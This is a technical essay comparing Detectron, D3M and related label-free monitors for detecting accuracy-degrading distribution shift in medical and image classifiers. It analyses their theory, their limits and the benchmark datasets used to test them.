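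The excess over the threshold shows only that disagreement came more easily than it usually does on source data, not how much accuracy has fallen. The 56% is also not an estimate of f's error rate, because the rivals can disagree with f far more often than f is wrong. In Ginsberg's calibration runs on CIFAR-10, they disagreed with f on roughly 12 to 26 of every 50 source images, although f was 87% accurate and so got only six or seven wrong on average.

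### Sampling rivals instead of training them

Nguyen and colleagues' Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) draws alternative predictions at random from the deployed model's own uncertainty, instead of searching for rival classifiers by training new ones for each batch.

The operator has to build the deployed model in two parts. A feature extractor, usually a neural network, turns each patch into a list of features. A "variational Bayesian last layer" then turns the features into a normal distribution over the class scores z, whereas an ordinary network would give one fixed score per class. To predict a label, the model averages the softmax probabilities over this distribution and picks the class with the highest average.

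Training maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound,

E[log softmax(z)_y] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z|x) is the distribution of scores for input x, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution that serves as the starting assumption. The first term rewards probability on the correct label y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p, and it discourages the layer from becoming more certain than the data justify.

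Calibration then uses held-out source patches, without their labels.

1. Draw m patches with replacement and record the model's prediction for each.
2. For each patch, draw K sets of scores from the last layer's distribution. Nguyen and colleagues use K = 5,000.
3. Divide the scores by a temperature τ, convert them into probabilities with softmax, and draw a random label from those probabilities.
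4. This gives K sets of labels for the whole batch. For each set, compute the share of patches whose random label differs from the model's prediction, and keep the largest of the K shares. This is the maximum disagreement rate, φ.
5. Repeat the procedure 1,000 times and store the values of φ in a reference set, Φ.

The operator computes φ for each deployment batch in the same way and raises an alarm if it reaches the 1 − α quantile of Φ. Nguyen and colleagues set α at 0.10 for their main comparisons. They stress that m, K and τ must be the same in calibration and deployment. For example, the largest of 10,000 shares tends to be higher than the largest of 5,000, so raising K only in deployment could cause false alarms.

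The maximum in step 4 comes from an idealised version of D3M, for which Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees. That version searches all classifiers in the model family whose error on source data is below a limit for the one that disagrees most with f on the batch. This search is impractical for a large network. Nguyen and colleagues describe the practical version on their project page as turning the search into a sampling problem.

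Sampling is a rough substitute because, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, it may produce rivals that exceed the limit on source error. The implementation they describe also draws scores for each patch separately, so a set of 50 random labels need not correspond to any single classifier. The disagreement rate then depends on how unsure the deployed model is about each patch. D3M will therefore tend to miss a shift on which the model is confidently wrong, whereas Detectron can uncover a disagreement even where the model is confident, because it trains on the new patches.

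### Setting the temperature

Only the last layer is random in D3M, so most sampled scores favor the same class as the average scores, and always taking the highest-scoring class would produce few disagreements on any batch. D3M instead draws labels at random according to the class probabilities, which produces more disagreements. A higher temperature τ increases them further by making the probabilities more even. For example, if a two-class model gives the less likely label a 5% probability at τ = 1, it gives that label 19% at τ = 2. Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 2 for Camelyon17-WILDS and 1 for the other datasets.

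Nguyen and colleagues report that too high a temperature can make the monitor raise an alarm on everything, which gives a perfect TPR but also the highest possible false-positive rate. They attribute this to overfitting Φ to the held-out data. Ties can have the same effect in small batches. Suppose τ is so high that every label from a two-class model is a coin flip. In a batch of ten, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 5,000 sets disagrees with the model on all ten patches. Nearly every value in Φ is then 100%, and so is the threshold, its 90th percentile. Almost any new batch also scores 100%, and the monitor raises an alarm because matching the threshold is enough.

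In the invented example, suppose a moderate temperature gives each of the 50 patches in a source batch a 10% chance of drawing the other label. An average set then contains five disagreements, and the largest number across 5,000 sets is typically about 14, which makes φ 28%. The 1,000 values in Φ vary because some source batches contain more doubtful patches than others. If 900 of those values correspond to 17 disagreements or fewer and the rest to 18 or more, the alarm starts at 18 when α = 0.10.

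If the model is less certain about the new hospital's patches and each has a 20% chance of drawing the other label, the maximum will typically be about 21. That gives a φ of 42%, and D3M raises an alarm.

### What each monitor needs in use

The main practical difference is when the work takes place. For every deployment batch, Detectron's operator needs the labelled training data and must fine-tune up to five copies of the model. D3M's operator needs only the model and Φ, and processes each batch with one forward pass (a single run of the model on the inputs), followed by random draws and counting.

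| | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | Any classifier the operator can retrain, including decision trees | A feature extractor with a Bayesian last layer |
| Source data needed in use | Labelled training and validation sets | None, only the stored values in Φ |
| Work for each batch | Train up to five classifiers | One forward pass, then sampling |
| Calibration | 100 rounds of training | 1,000 rounds of sampling |
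| Main practical weakness | Cost of training, and overfitting if it runs too long | Sampling noise and sensitivity to settings |

Access to training data matters in medicine because the hospital using a model may have no right to see the patient records used to train it. Storage can also be a problem, particularly on small devices. For Camelyon17-WILDS, Ginsberg and colleagues reduced the training load by sampling 50,000 training patches at random in each epoch, but the operator still has to keep the full set available.

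Detectron is practical to run on small models, though much larger ones would take longer. Ginsberg reports that five ResNet-18 networks, which are fairly small image classifiers, can train in about two minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 100 calibration runs would take a little over three hours. The operator can complete them before deployment but has to repeat them for each batch size. Each new batch then takes about two minutes, which is acceptable for a daily check but slow for a monitor that has to respond immediately.

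D3M does most of its computation before deployment. Nguyen and colleagues report that this takes under five minutes in total for UCI Heart Disease, under ten for CIFAR-10 and under an hour for Camelyon17-WILDS. But D3M is sensitive to its settings, so for each batch size they first had to search for settings that gave a low false-positive rate on source batches and a high true-positive rate on the deteriorating shift. A hospital can measure the false-positive rate on its own data, but it usually can't measure the true-positive rate because it has no example of the shift it is trying to catch.

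Even with good settings, some of Nguyen and colleagues' runs had a false-positive rate above 10% on fresh source data. They excluded these runs from their reported TPRs and repeated the process until ten runs met the limit. They suggest that a hospital with this problem enlarge Φ or look for more stable settings. The method's TPRs also varied more between runs than those of other monitors, which they attribute to the layers of approximation between the idealised method and the practical one.

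The Bayesian last layer also limits which models D3M can monitor. According to the project page, the feature extractor can come from a large vision or language model, but the method doesn't yet work for models that classify by following instructions in a prompt. A hospital that bought a finished classifier would have to replace the classifier's last layer and train the new layer on labelled data before using D3M. Detectron can start from the classifier as it is, if the vendor supplies the training data and a way to retrain the classifier.

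## Can unlabelled data show whether a shift is harmful?

Detectron and D3M count how often rival classifiers disagree with f, but a hospital wants to know how often f is wrong. Sometimes no statistic computed from unlabelled data can measure that error rate, as an example with a single input feature shows.

Suppose each input is a number x between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 above some true threshold and 0 below it. The source distribution P is uniform on [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], so the training data contain nothing between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier f predicts 1 above 0.5. The deployment distribution Q is uniform on [0.4, 0.6].

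If the true threshold is 0.5, f makes no errors on Q and the shift is benign. If it is 0.59, f mislabels every x between 0.5 and 0.59, which is 45% of Q. Both thresholds lie in the gap, so the source labels are the same in either case. The unlabelled inputs from Q are also the same, so a monitor raises an alarm with the same probability whichever threshold is correct. That probability is its TPR if the threshold is 0.59 and its false-positive rate on benign shift if the threshold is 0.5, so a monitor that detects 90% of the harmful batches would also raise a false alarm on 90% of the benign ones.

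A larger batch of unlabelled inputs gives a more precise estimate of Q, but it can't show which labelling rule is correct. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about a related task, predicting a set of plausible labels for each input. The problem remains even when only some of the inputs shift. If 20% of deployment inputs fall in the gap and the rest still come from P, f's error is 0 under one threshold and 9% under the other.

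### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

The threshold example is a covariate shift, because the same true threshold applies to both P and Q. In a pure concept shift, the distribution of inputs doesn't change, so a monitor without labels has even less information. As *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains, a statistic computed only from the inputs keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do, however the labels change.

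Under pure concept shift, the TPR equals the in-distribution false-positive rate. A monitor that raises an alarm on 5% of source batches will catch such a shift 5% of the time, even if every correct label in a two-class problem has reversed and a classifier's accuracy has fallen from 96% to 4%. Ginsberg and colleagues confine their definition of harmful shift to covariate shift, which they describe as the only type a monitor can identify without labels.

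### D3M's substitute for deterioration

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised D3M, which searches all suitable rivals instead of a sample of them. They assume that there are two classes and that a fixed function g, from the same family of classifiers H as f, gives the correct labels. Because they can't measure err(f; Q) without labels, they replace deterioration with a condition they call disagreement-based post-deployment deterioration. It holds if some rival is at least as accurate as f on P but disagrees with f more often on Q than on P.

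Let ε_f be f's error on P, and let H_p be the set of classifiers in H whose error on P is at most ε_f. For each h in H_p, let dis_P(h) and dis_Q(h) be the shares of inputs from P and Q on which h disagrees with f. The theory uses three quantities:

- ε_p = max dis_P(h), the most that any classifier in H_p disagrees with f on source data;
- ε_q = max dis_Q(h), the same maximum on deployment data;
- ξ = max [dis_Q(h) − dis_P(h)], the largest increase in disagreement for any one classifier.

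A shift is deteriorating by disagreement when ξ is above zero. But the monitor compares the two maxima, which may come from different rivals, so it responds to ε_q − ε_p. Nguyen and colleagues prove that

ξ ≥ ε_q − ε_p ≥ ξ − 2ε_f,

so the two measures are close when f is accurate on source data.

In the threshold example, suppose H contains every threshold. The rivals that fit the source data as well as f have thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6. None of them disagrees with f on P, so ε_p is 0. The rivals at 0.4 and 0.6 each disagree with f on half of Q, so ε_q and ξ are both 50%. The idealised monitor finds no disagreement in calibration, so its alarm threshold is zero. On any batch from Q, the rival at 0.4 or the one at 0.6 disagrees with f on at least half the inputs, so the monitor always raises an alarm. If the true threshold is 0.5, the monitor's benign-shift false-positive rate is 100%.

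Nguyen and colleagues write on their project page that a monitor needs a quantity that changes if and only if the model deteriorates, and that the disagreement rate is such a quantity when the cause is covariate shift. The example contradicts the "only if", because its covariate shift raises disagreement without causing errors.

If a covariate shift raises f's error, ξ must be above zero. The correct rule g makes no errors on P, so it belongs to H_p, and its disagreement rate with f is f's error rate, which is higher on Q than on P. Every covariate shift that raises f's error is therefore deteriorating by disagreement, and every one that is benign by disagreement is benign by error. But many shifts that are benign by error, such as the one in the example, are deteriorating by disagreement.

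### What the theorems guarantee

D3M's guarantee against false positives applies only when ξ = 0, so it doesn't cover the threshold example. Corollary A.4 of Nguyen and colleagues states that, for such shifts,

false-positive rate ≤ α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−nε₀² + d)).

Here n is the number of labelled training examples, and d is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. The monitor accepts only rivals whose error on the training data is at least ε₀ below ε_f. The O(·) term allows for rivals that pass this check by chance, and it omits a constant factor.

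That term becomes small once nε₀² is well above d. With ε₀ = 0.05 and the 302,436 training patches in Camelyon17-WILDS, nε₀² is 756. A neural network with millions of weights generally has a VC dimension far above that, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Nguyen and colleagues present it as practical for linear models, forests and other families with a manageable VC dimension.

Even for small families, the corollary is too strong as stated. Suppose five rivals all disagree with f on the same 10% of source patches, where they are right and f is wrong. At the new hospital, each rival disagrees with f on a different 10% of patches. No rival's disagreement rate has changed, so ξ = 0. If one of the five is the correct rule, f's error is still 10%. But the monitor uses the largest of the five disagreement counts, which tends to be higher when the counts differ than when they are all the same.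 With batches of 50 and α = 0.10, the monitor raises an alarm when any rival disagrees with f on more than eight patches. That happens on 6% of source batches but on at least 26% of batches from the new hospital. Larger batches don't remove the problem.

The position is better when the rivals disagree strictly less on the new data. Theorem A.3 states that, if ε_q < ε_p, the operator can reduce α in the bound to any smaller value γ with a batch size of order

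m ~ ((1 − √δ)/(ε_p − ε_q))² × (d_p + ln(1/γ)),

where d_p is the VC dimension of H_p and δ = (d_p + ln(1/α))/(d_p + ln(1/γ)). The more the maximum disagreement falls, the fewer patches this takes.

Theorem A.5 concerns true positives. If ε_q > ε_p, then for any miss rate β that the operator chooses,

TPR ≥ (1 − β) × (1 − O(exp(−nε₀² + d))),

with a batch size of order

m ~ ((1 + √δ)/(ξ − 2ε_f))² × (d_p + ln(1/β)),

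where δ now contains β in place of γ. Halving ξ − 2ε_f quadruples the batch. A "true positive" in this theorem is an alarm on a shift that is deteriorating by disagreement, so it includes the alarms in the threshold example even when f makes no errors.

The monitor can also miss real deterioration. By Theorem A.6, the TPR is only of order α when ξ is above zero but ε_q ≤ ε_p, so the monitor does little better than raising alarms at random. Suppose f is wrong on the 5% of source patches that are blurred. One rival is right on these but wrong on another 5%, which show folded tissue, so it is as accurate as f and disagrees with f on 10% of patches. At the new hospital, 8% of patches are blurred and 1% are folded. The error of f rises from 5% to 8%, but the rival's disagreement rate falls from 10% to 9%.

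This rival always sets the maximum if the only other candidate is the correct rule, which disagrees with f only on blurred patches. With batches of 50 and α = 0.10, the monitor raises an alarm on 6% of source batches and 3% of batches from the new hospital. Alarms are rarer at the new hospital even though the model performs worse there, because the fall in folded patches outweighs the rise in blurred ones.

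Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is to train f to a lower error. This helps because, by the inequality above, ε_q must exceed ε_p whenever ξ is greater than 2ε_f. The harm the monitor can miss in this way is also limited. If g belongs to H and the labelling rule hasn't changed, f's error on Q is at most ε_q. In these missed cases, ε_q is at most ε_p, which can't exceed 2ε_f, so the error can at most double.

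All these results concern the idealised search, and the practical version of D3M inherits them only approximately.

The theory behind CALD leaves a similar gap. CALD briefly retrains part of the deployed model to disagree with its own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a labelled set of source examples. It raises an alarm when the final loss on the source examples is unusually low. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this loss is lower on average when the shift is severe enough, but they measure severity by the distance between the input distributions. They acknowledge that the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it. In the threshold example, CALD would get the same inputs and source labels in both cases, so it couldn't tell them apart.

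### The lemma that links disagreement to error

Nguyen and colleagues do try to show that, for some shifts, disagreement-based deterioration is equivalent to a real rise in error. Their Lemma A.1 assumes that the labelling rule is the same on P and Q and that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most κ. With ε as f's error on P, it requires a rival h for which

dis_Q(h) − dis_P(h) ≥ 2(κ + ε).

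No actual shift can meet this condition. Let A be the set of inputs on which h and f disagree. The left side is then Q(A) − P(A), and total variation is the largest such difference over all sets. The gap in disagreement is therefore at most κ, which is less than 2(κ + ε) whenever P and Q differ. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that ξ equals the total variation distance minus a nonnegative quantity, which implies the same limit. The lemma appears in this form in the November 2025 version of the paper, which has a NeurIPS footer.

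The triangle inequality gives a condition that a shift can satisfy. For any rival h,

err(f; Q) − err(f; P) ≥ [dis_Q(h) − dis_P(h)] − [err(h; P) + err(h; Q)].

Extra disagreement thus proves deterioration if it exceeds the rival's combined error on P and Q. In the threshold example, the rival at 0.6 disagrees with f on 50% of Q. If the true threshold is 0.59, this rival is wrong on only 5% of Q, so f's error must have risen by at least 45 percentage points. If the true threshold is 0.5, the rival is wrong on 50% of Q, so the inequality doesn't establish any rise in f's error. To use this result, a hospital would need labels from Q or an assumption about the rival's error there.

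### What an alarm can mean

A defender of disagreement tests can reply that an alarm can mean that accuracy on the new data is not established, not necessarily that it has fallen. Ginsberg and colleagues describe harmful shift as a change after which f "can no longer be assumed to generalize". Nguyen and colleagues give a similar intuition for their substitute definition, under which a shift is deteriorating if it leaves us uncertain of f's performance.

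On this reading, the alarm in the threshold example is correct whichever threshold is the true one. The training data show only that the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so f's error on Q could be anything from 0 to 50%. A hospital would want to know this before relying on the predictions, even if f later turned out to be perfect.

If the correct rule belongs to H and hasn't changed, ε_q is an upper limit on f's error on Q. The idealised monitor raises an alarm when this limit appears higher than it was on source data. A low ε_q is therefore good evidence that f still works, but f may or may not still work when ε_q is high.

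*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) formalises the same asymmetry. A learning algorithm receives labelled data from the source distribution P and unlabelled data from the deployment distribution Q, runs a test on them, and produces a classifier. If the data pass the test, the classifier must have low error on Q. The data must also pass, with high probability, whenever the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q. But they may fail when the shift is benign, so a failure doesn't show that the classifier is inaccurate.

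A certificate of this kind still needs an assumption about the labels. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the model to regression, and its error guarantee depends partly on λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on P and Q. If no classifier does well on both, λ is large and the certificate is weak. In the threshold example, λ is zero whichever threshold is correct, because the correct threshold makes no errors anywhere. A low λ therefore shows that a good classifier exists, but not whether f is that classifier.

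The choice of H also affects how informative the alarm is. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when H is very flexible, ξ is above zero for most shifts, so an alarm is little more informative than one from a general shift detector.

If, as the reply holds, an alarm means only that accuracy is unknown, the operator should have a pathologist label some of the new patches rather than withdraw the classifier. A monitor that raises this kind of alarm on a benign shift has still failed to separate benign from deteriorating shifts, so its benign-shift false-positive rate should include such alarms.

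### Assumptions that restore the link to error

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on Q cannot be calculated without labels from Q unless an assumption about the shift leaves only one possible P(y|x) on Q. This holds even if the source distribution and the deployment inputs are known perfectly. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier.

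Covariate shift is enough if every kind of input in Q also occurs in P. The operator can then weight each labelled source example by how much more common its input is in Q:

err(f; Q) = E_P[ (q(x)/p(x)) × 1{f(x) ≠ y} ],

where p and q are the input densities and 1{·} is 1 when f is wrong and 0 otherwise. Take the classifier that fails only on blurred patches, which make up 4% of the source data and 10% of the new hospital's. Each blurred source patch gets a weight of 2.5, and the estimated error is 4% × 2.5 = 10%. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, offer a method for estimating the performance of two-class models on tabular data under covariate shift. Weighting fails in the threshold example because P contains no inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 to weight. Unlabelled data can at least reveal that problem.

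An operator can also estimate the error under label shift by weighting each class according to how much its frequency has changed. But the operator has to know which assumption applies. Garg and colleagues use a pair of normal distributions to show that the same data can imply different errors under covariate shift and label shift.

The tumour classifier that is right on 80% of tumour patches and 95% of normal ones is a simpler example. Suppose the monitor can observe only the classifier's prediction for each patch. Half the source patches contain tumour, so the classifier's error there is 12.5% and it labels 42.5% of patches as tumour. At the new hospital it labels 57.5% as tumour.

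- Under label shift, the share of tumour patches has risen to 70% and the error to 15.5%.
- Under covariate shift, the classifier is still wrong on 5.9% of the patches it labels as tumour and 17.4% of those it labels as normal. More patches now fall in the group with fewer mistakes, so the error has dropped to 10.8%.

The same unlabelled data therefore imply deterioration under one assumption and improvement under the other.

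A weaker assumption can limit the error without determining it. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* lists a bounded joint density ratio among the assumptions that can make guarantees without labels possible. If no combination of input and label is more than twice as common in Q as in P, a model with 4% error on P has at most 8% error on Q. A hospital that could tolerate 8% error would not need an alarm. But unlabelled data can't confirm this assumption, because it covers labels as well as inputs.

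Another approach, Garg and colleagues' Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), relies on f's confidence remaining a guide to its accuracy. The operator chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals f's error rate on the source data. The share of deployment inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate in deployment. If 4% of source patches and 10% of new patches fall below the threshold, the estimate rises from 4% to 10%.

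ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across tests that included WILDS, CIFAR and MNIST. This is good evidence that confidence often tracks accuracy on the kinds of shift researchers study, and the impossibility results don't show how often it fails to. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that ATC, like every such method, must fail on some shifts. In the threshold example, it would give the same estimate whether f's true error was 0 or 45%.

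An operator who doubts all these assumptions needs at least a few labels from deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* presents a method that uses a small set of labels to limit false alarms about harm itself, without assuming anything about the type of shift.

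## Which datasets serve as harmful shifts, and how is the harm established?

To test whether a monitor catches harmful shifts, researchers need shifts whose effect on accuracy they already know, so they use datasets with labels for both the source and target data. They train a classifier on the source data, compare its accuracy on source and target data, and call the shift deteriorating if accuracy is lower on the target. They then hide the target labels from the monitor. Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron this way on CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17-WILDS and UCI Heart Disease. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three datasets and a set of hospital records.

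### CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Its makers drew them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures returned by search engines for about 75,000 keywords, and paid students to select those that clearly showed the right object. The standard test set has 10,000 of these photographs, and researchers tuned their models against it for years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested whether the published accuracies would hold on previously unused images.

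They went back to Tiny Images and repeated the original procedure as closely as they could.

1. They traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and listed the 25 most common keywords in each class. The most common one for airplanes was "stealth bomber".
2. One researcher played the part of the student annotators, looking through the CIFAR-10 images for each keyword and choosing similar ones from those left over. This produced about 9,000 candidates.
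3. A second researcher threw out any that were unclear or broke the original labelling rules.
4. They sampled 2,000 of the remaining images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates.

The researchers finished the new test set before running any classifier on it. Every classifier then did worse on it than on the original. The first report gave drops of 4 to 10 percentage points. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports drops of 3 to 15 points with a larger set of models.

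| Classifier | CIFAR-10 test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with learned augmentation | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%.

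Because the slope is greater than 1, better classifiers lose less accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The ResNet-18 that Ginsberg and colleagues monitored was weak compared with the classifiers in the table. It scored 87% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-10.1, slightly better than the 74% that the line predicts. The strongest model of 2019 lost only about 3 points, and if the trend has continued, current classifiers lose no more than a few. For them, CIFAR-10.1 would be a much milder shift than it was for the ResNet-18.

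Recht and colleagues tested several explanations for the drop. Sampling error is too small to explain it, since the 95% confidence interval for a sample of 2,000 images is only about 1.2 points either way. Overuse of the old test set should have inflated the scores of newer models most, so their advantage should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew. They acknowledge that this check would miss a loss that was the same for every model. About 8% of the old test images were near-copies of training images, which explains at most one point. Retuning a VGG network improved its accuracy on the new set by half a point.

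A small experiment suggests that the new images are labelled correctly and are harder only for machines. Nine graduate students labelled the images that classifiers found most difficult in each set, and on average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones. This result is also consistent with covariate shift, which Detectron and D3M both assume.

The remaining explanation is a slight difference in how people selected the images. Recht and colleagues found support for this in ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They built three new test sets from one pool of correctly labelled candidates, and average accuracy varied by 14 percentage points depending on how readily crowdworkers had matched the images to their classes. They could not identify which visual features caused the difference.

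Neural networks also failed to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones. Several were trained to do this using 3,200 examples, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So a domain classifier can almost entirely miss a change that lowers many classifiers' accuracy by 8 points or more, and a classifier two-sample test has little signal to detect here.

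### Camelyon17-WILDS

The tumour patches in Camelyon17-WILDS come from 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A patch counts as tumour if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour tissue. Hospitals 1 to 3 supply the training data, hospital 4 supplies 34,904 patches for choosing between models, and hospital 5 supplies the 85,054 test patches. *WILDS* explains that hospital 5 became the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the benchmark shows close to the worst case among these five hospitals.

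The *WILDS* baseline is a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained from scratch ten times with different random seeds. Its accuracy averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% on hospital 4 and 70.3% on hospital 5. The standard deviation across seeds was 6.4 points on hospital 5, so two runs could easily differ by 10 points there. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports 96.6%, 78.7% and 67.3% for a more recent run of the same architecture.

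Ginsberg and colleagues report a smaller drop for their ResNet-18, from 93% to 81%. They say they trained it similarly to their CIFAR-10 model, which started from ImageNet weights. This pretraining may have made it more robust than a network trained from scratch.

A lower score at hospital 5 could also mean that its patches are harder for any classifier. To check, *WILDS* moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy on those nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the drop in accuracy came from the lack of training data from that hospital.

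Recht and colleagues ran a comparable check on CIFAR-10.1 and got a different result. They added about 1,000 of the new images to a VGG network's training data and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% with one random split and to 85.4% with another. In both experiments, the added examples made up about 2% of the training set.

Both shifts count as deteriorating, even though the lost accuracy is much easier to recover in one than in the other. After an alarm at hospital 5, an operator could recover about half of it by labelling one slide, whereas labelling a similar share of new images would barely help on CIFAR-10.1.

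*WILDS* left out a dataset of New York police stops because its performance gaps did not seem to come from distribution shift. The task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon, and performance differed greatly between racial groups and locations. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst performance did not reduce the gaps, which suggested that the data for those groups were noisier. A model that moved from an easy location to a difficult one would still make more errors, so a deterioration monitor should raise an alarm.

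The main weakness of Camelyon17-WILDS is its small number of slides. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scan, so 85,054 patches from ten slides are much less informative than the same number from thousands of patients. The held-out source patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a comparison of models' accuracy before and after shifts, uses these held-out patches as its in-distribution test set. The classifier's 93% score therefore comes from slides that also supplied its training patches, so some of the drop at hospital 5 might also occur on a new slide from hospital 1.

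In *PRISM*, a benchmark of pathology models, Koyun (2026) also splits each hospital's data by patch and treats the resulting in-distribution scores as an upper bound. Splitting by slide would have produced partitions with anywhere from 0.1% to 83% tumour patches, because the tumour tissue is unevenly spread.

This affects false alarms as well as accuracy. An operator who calibrates a monitor on patches from familiar slides sets the threshold by how much those slides vary, but every new patient brings a new slide. If slides from the same hospital differ noticeably from each other, a monitor calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate could have a much higher rate in use, even at the hospital where its classifier was trained.

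### UCI Heart Disease

The UCI Heart Disease data describe 920 patients from four databases, from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and the Veterans Affairs hospital in Long Beach, California. Ginsberg and colleagues train on Cleveland and Hungary and use Switzerland and Long Beach as the target. The original label grades the narrowing of major blood vessels from 0 to 4, and they reduce it to a yes-or-no diagnosis. To limit missing values, they keep nine of the 76 recorded attributes, including age, sex, type of chest pain, blood pressure and cholesterol.

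The monitored models were boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The trees' AUROC fell from 0.88 on source patients to 0.70 on target patients. The network's fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than chance, meaning that it gave healthy target patients a higher risk score than sick ones more often than the reverse.

Concept shift could explain the reversal, and it would break the assumption behind Detectron. But the trees still ranked the same patients fairly well, so the relation between features and disease can't have reversed completely. The network may instead have extrapolated badly to unfamiliar combinations of values.

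The remaining missing values are another possible cause. Ginsberg and colleagues filled them in using software that estimates the distribution of the features and inserts likely values. If one hospital rarely measured cholesterol, most of its cholesterol figures would be estimates, and a monitor could raise an alarm because of how the researchers prepared the data.

Harm is measured here by AUROC, unlike in the image datasets. Deterioration is defined by a model's errors, but AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every risk score rose by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but more patients without the disease would cross the threshold for a diagnosis. The network's AUROC fell far enough to leave little doubt about harm, but a stable AUROC would not have shown that a shift was benign.

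The dataset is also very small. After training and validation, only 119 source patients are left for testing. Two random batches of 50 drawn from them share 21 patients on average, so 100 calibration batches provide much less information than 100 independent batches would. The target has 323 patients, each of whom appears in about 15 of 100 batches of 50. Such an experiment can show how reliably a monitor detects the difference between these particular groups of patients, but it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform at a fifth hospital.

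### Harm depends on the model

Harm depends on a particular model's errors, so the same dataset can be harmful for one model and benign for another. With a margin of 5 points, CIFAR-10.1 is a benign shift for the PyramidNet in the table and a deteriorating one for the VGG network. On the heart data, two models whose source AUROCs differed by 0.03 lost 0.18 and 0.43 AUROC. On Camelyon17-WILDS, changing only the random seed can change the performance drop by several points.

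Even a change of hospital may be harmless for some models. *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026) describes a model for locating tumours on slides that was trained on the earlier Camelyon16 collection and tested without retraining on 44 Camelyon17 slides. According to the paper, the Camelyon17 slides came from other medical centres and newer scanners. The average AUROC for the model's main tumour score was 0.955 on these slides, compared with 0.953 on Camelyon16.

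This result is based on a separate AUROC for each slide, so it shows that the model still ranked patches well within slides after the move, but not that its error rate stayed the same. If a darker stain raised the scores of all patches on a slide equally, the AUROC would not change, but a fixed alarm threshold for tumours would produce more errors.

An evaluator therefore has to measure the performance drop for the model under test, using the metric that matters in deployment. A published drop for another architecture is only a guide. For example, D3M needs a classifier with a Bayesian last layer, so the drops measured for Detectron's classifiers can't establish the drop for D3M's classifier on the same data. When results vary between seeds as much as they do at hospital 5, the evaluator should also measure each trained copy separately.

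### What a matched benign shift would need

All three datasets serve as positives, so they provide no false-positive rate for benign shift. Detectron's CIFAR-10 classifier shows why that matters. It is wrong on 13% of source images and 23% of CIFAR-10.1 images. Suppose someone had the correct labels for a batch of 50 and raised an alarm at 12 or more mistakes, the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms on source batches below 5%. That alarm would catch only 49% of batches from CIFAR-10.1.

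The entropy version of Detectron catches 92% without any labels, so it must be using more than the number of mistakes in the batch. It may be recognising the kinds of image that are difficult for its classifier, which is what an operator wants, or it may be responding to differences that have no effect on accuracy. Testing it on benign shifts would help to distinguish these explanations.

Benign shifts are scarce in public benchmarks partly because researchers discard them. *WILDS* includes only datasets on which standard models lose a lot of accuracy. It also reports, for example, that many shifts between years and product categories in Amazon reviews caused only modest drops. Such shifts would be useful negatives for testing a monitor, provided the monitored model's accuracy loss falls within the margin.

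A benign shift used as a negative must also be about as easy to detect as the harmful shift used as the positive. If the benign shift is tiny, a monitor will raise no alarm whether or not it can tell harmful shifts from benign ones. The rotated-digit experiment by Ginsberg and colleagues shows how to construct such a pair. Their network was trained on angles from 0 to 80 degrees in steps of 20, and it stayed accurate up to 85 degrees but did worse beyond that. For this network, a batch of digits at 50 degrees is a benign shift and a batch at 110 degrees is a deteriorating one. For a network trained only on upright digits, the shift to 50 degrees would probably be harmful too.

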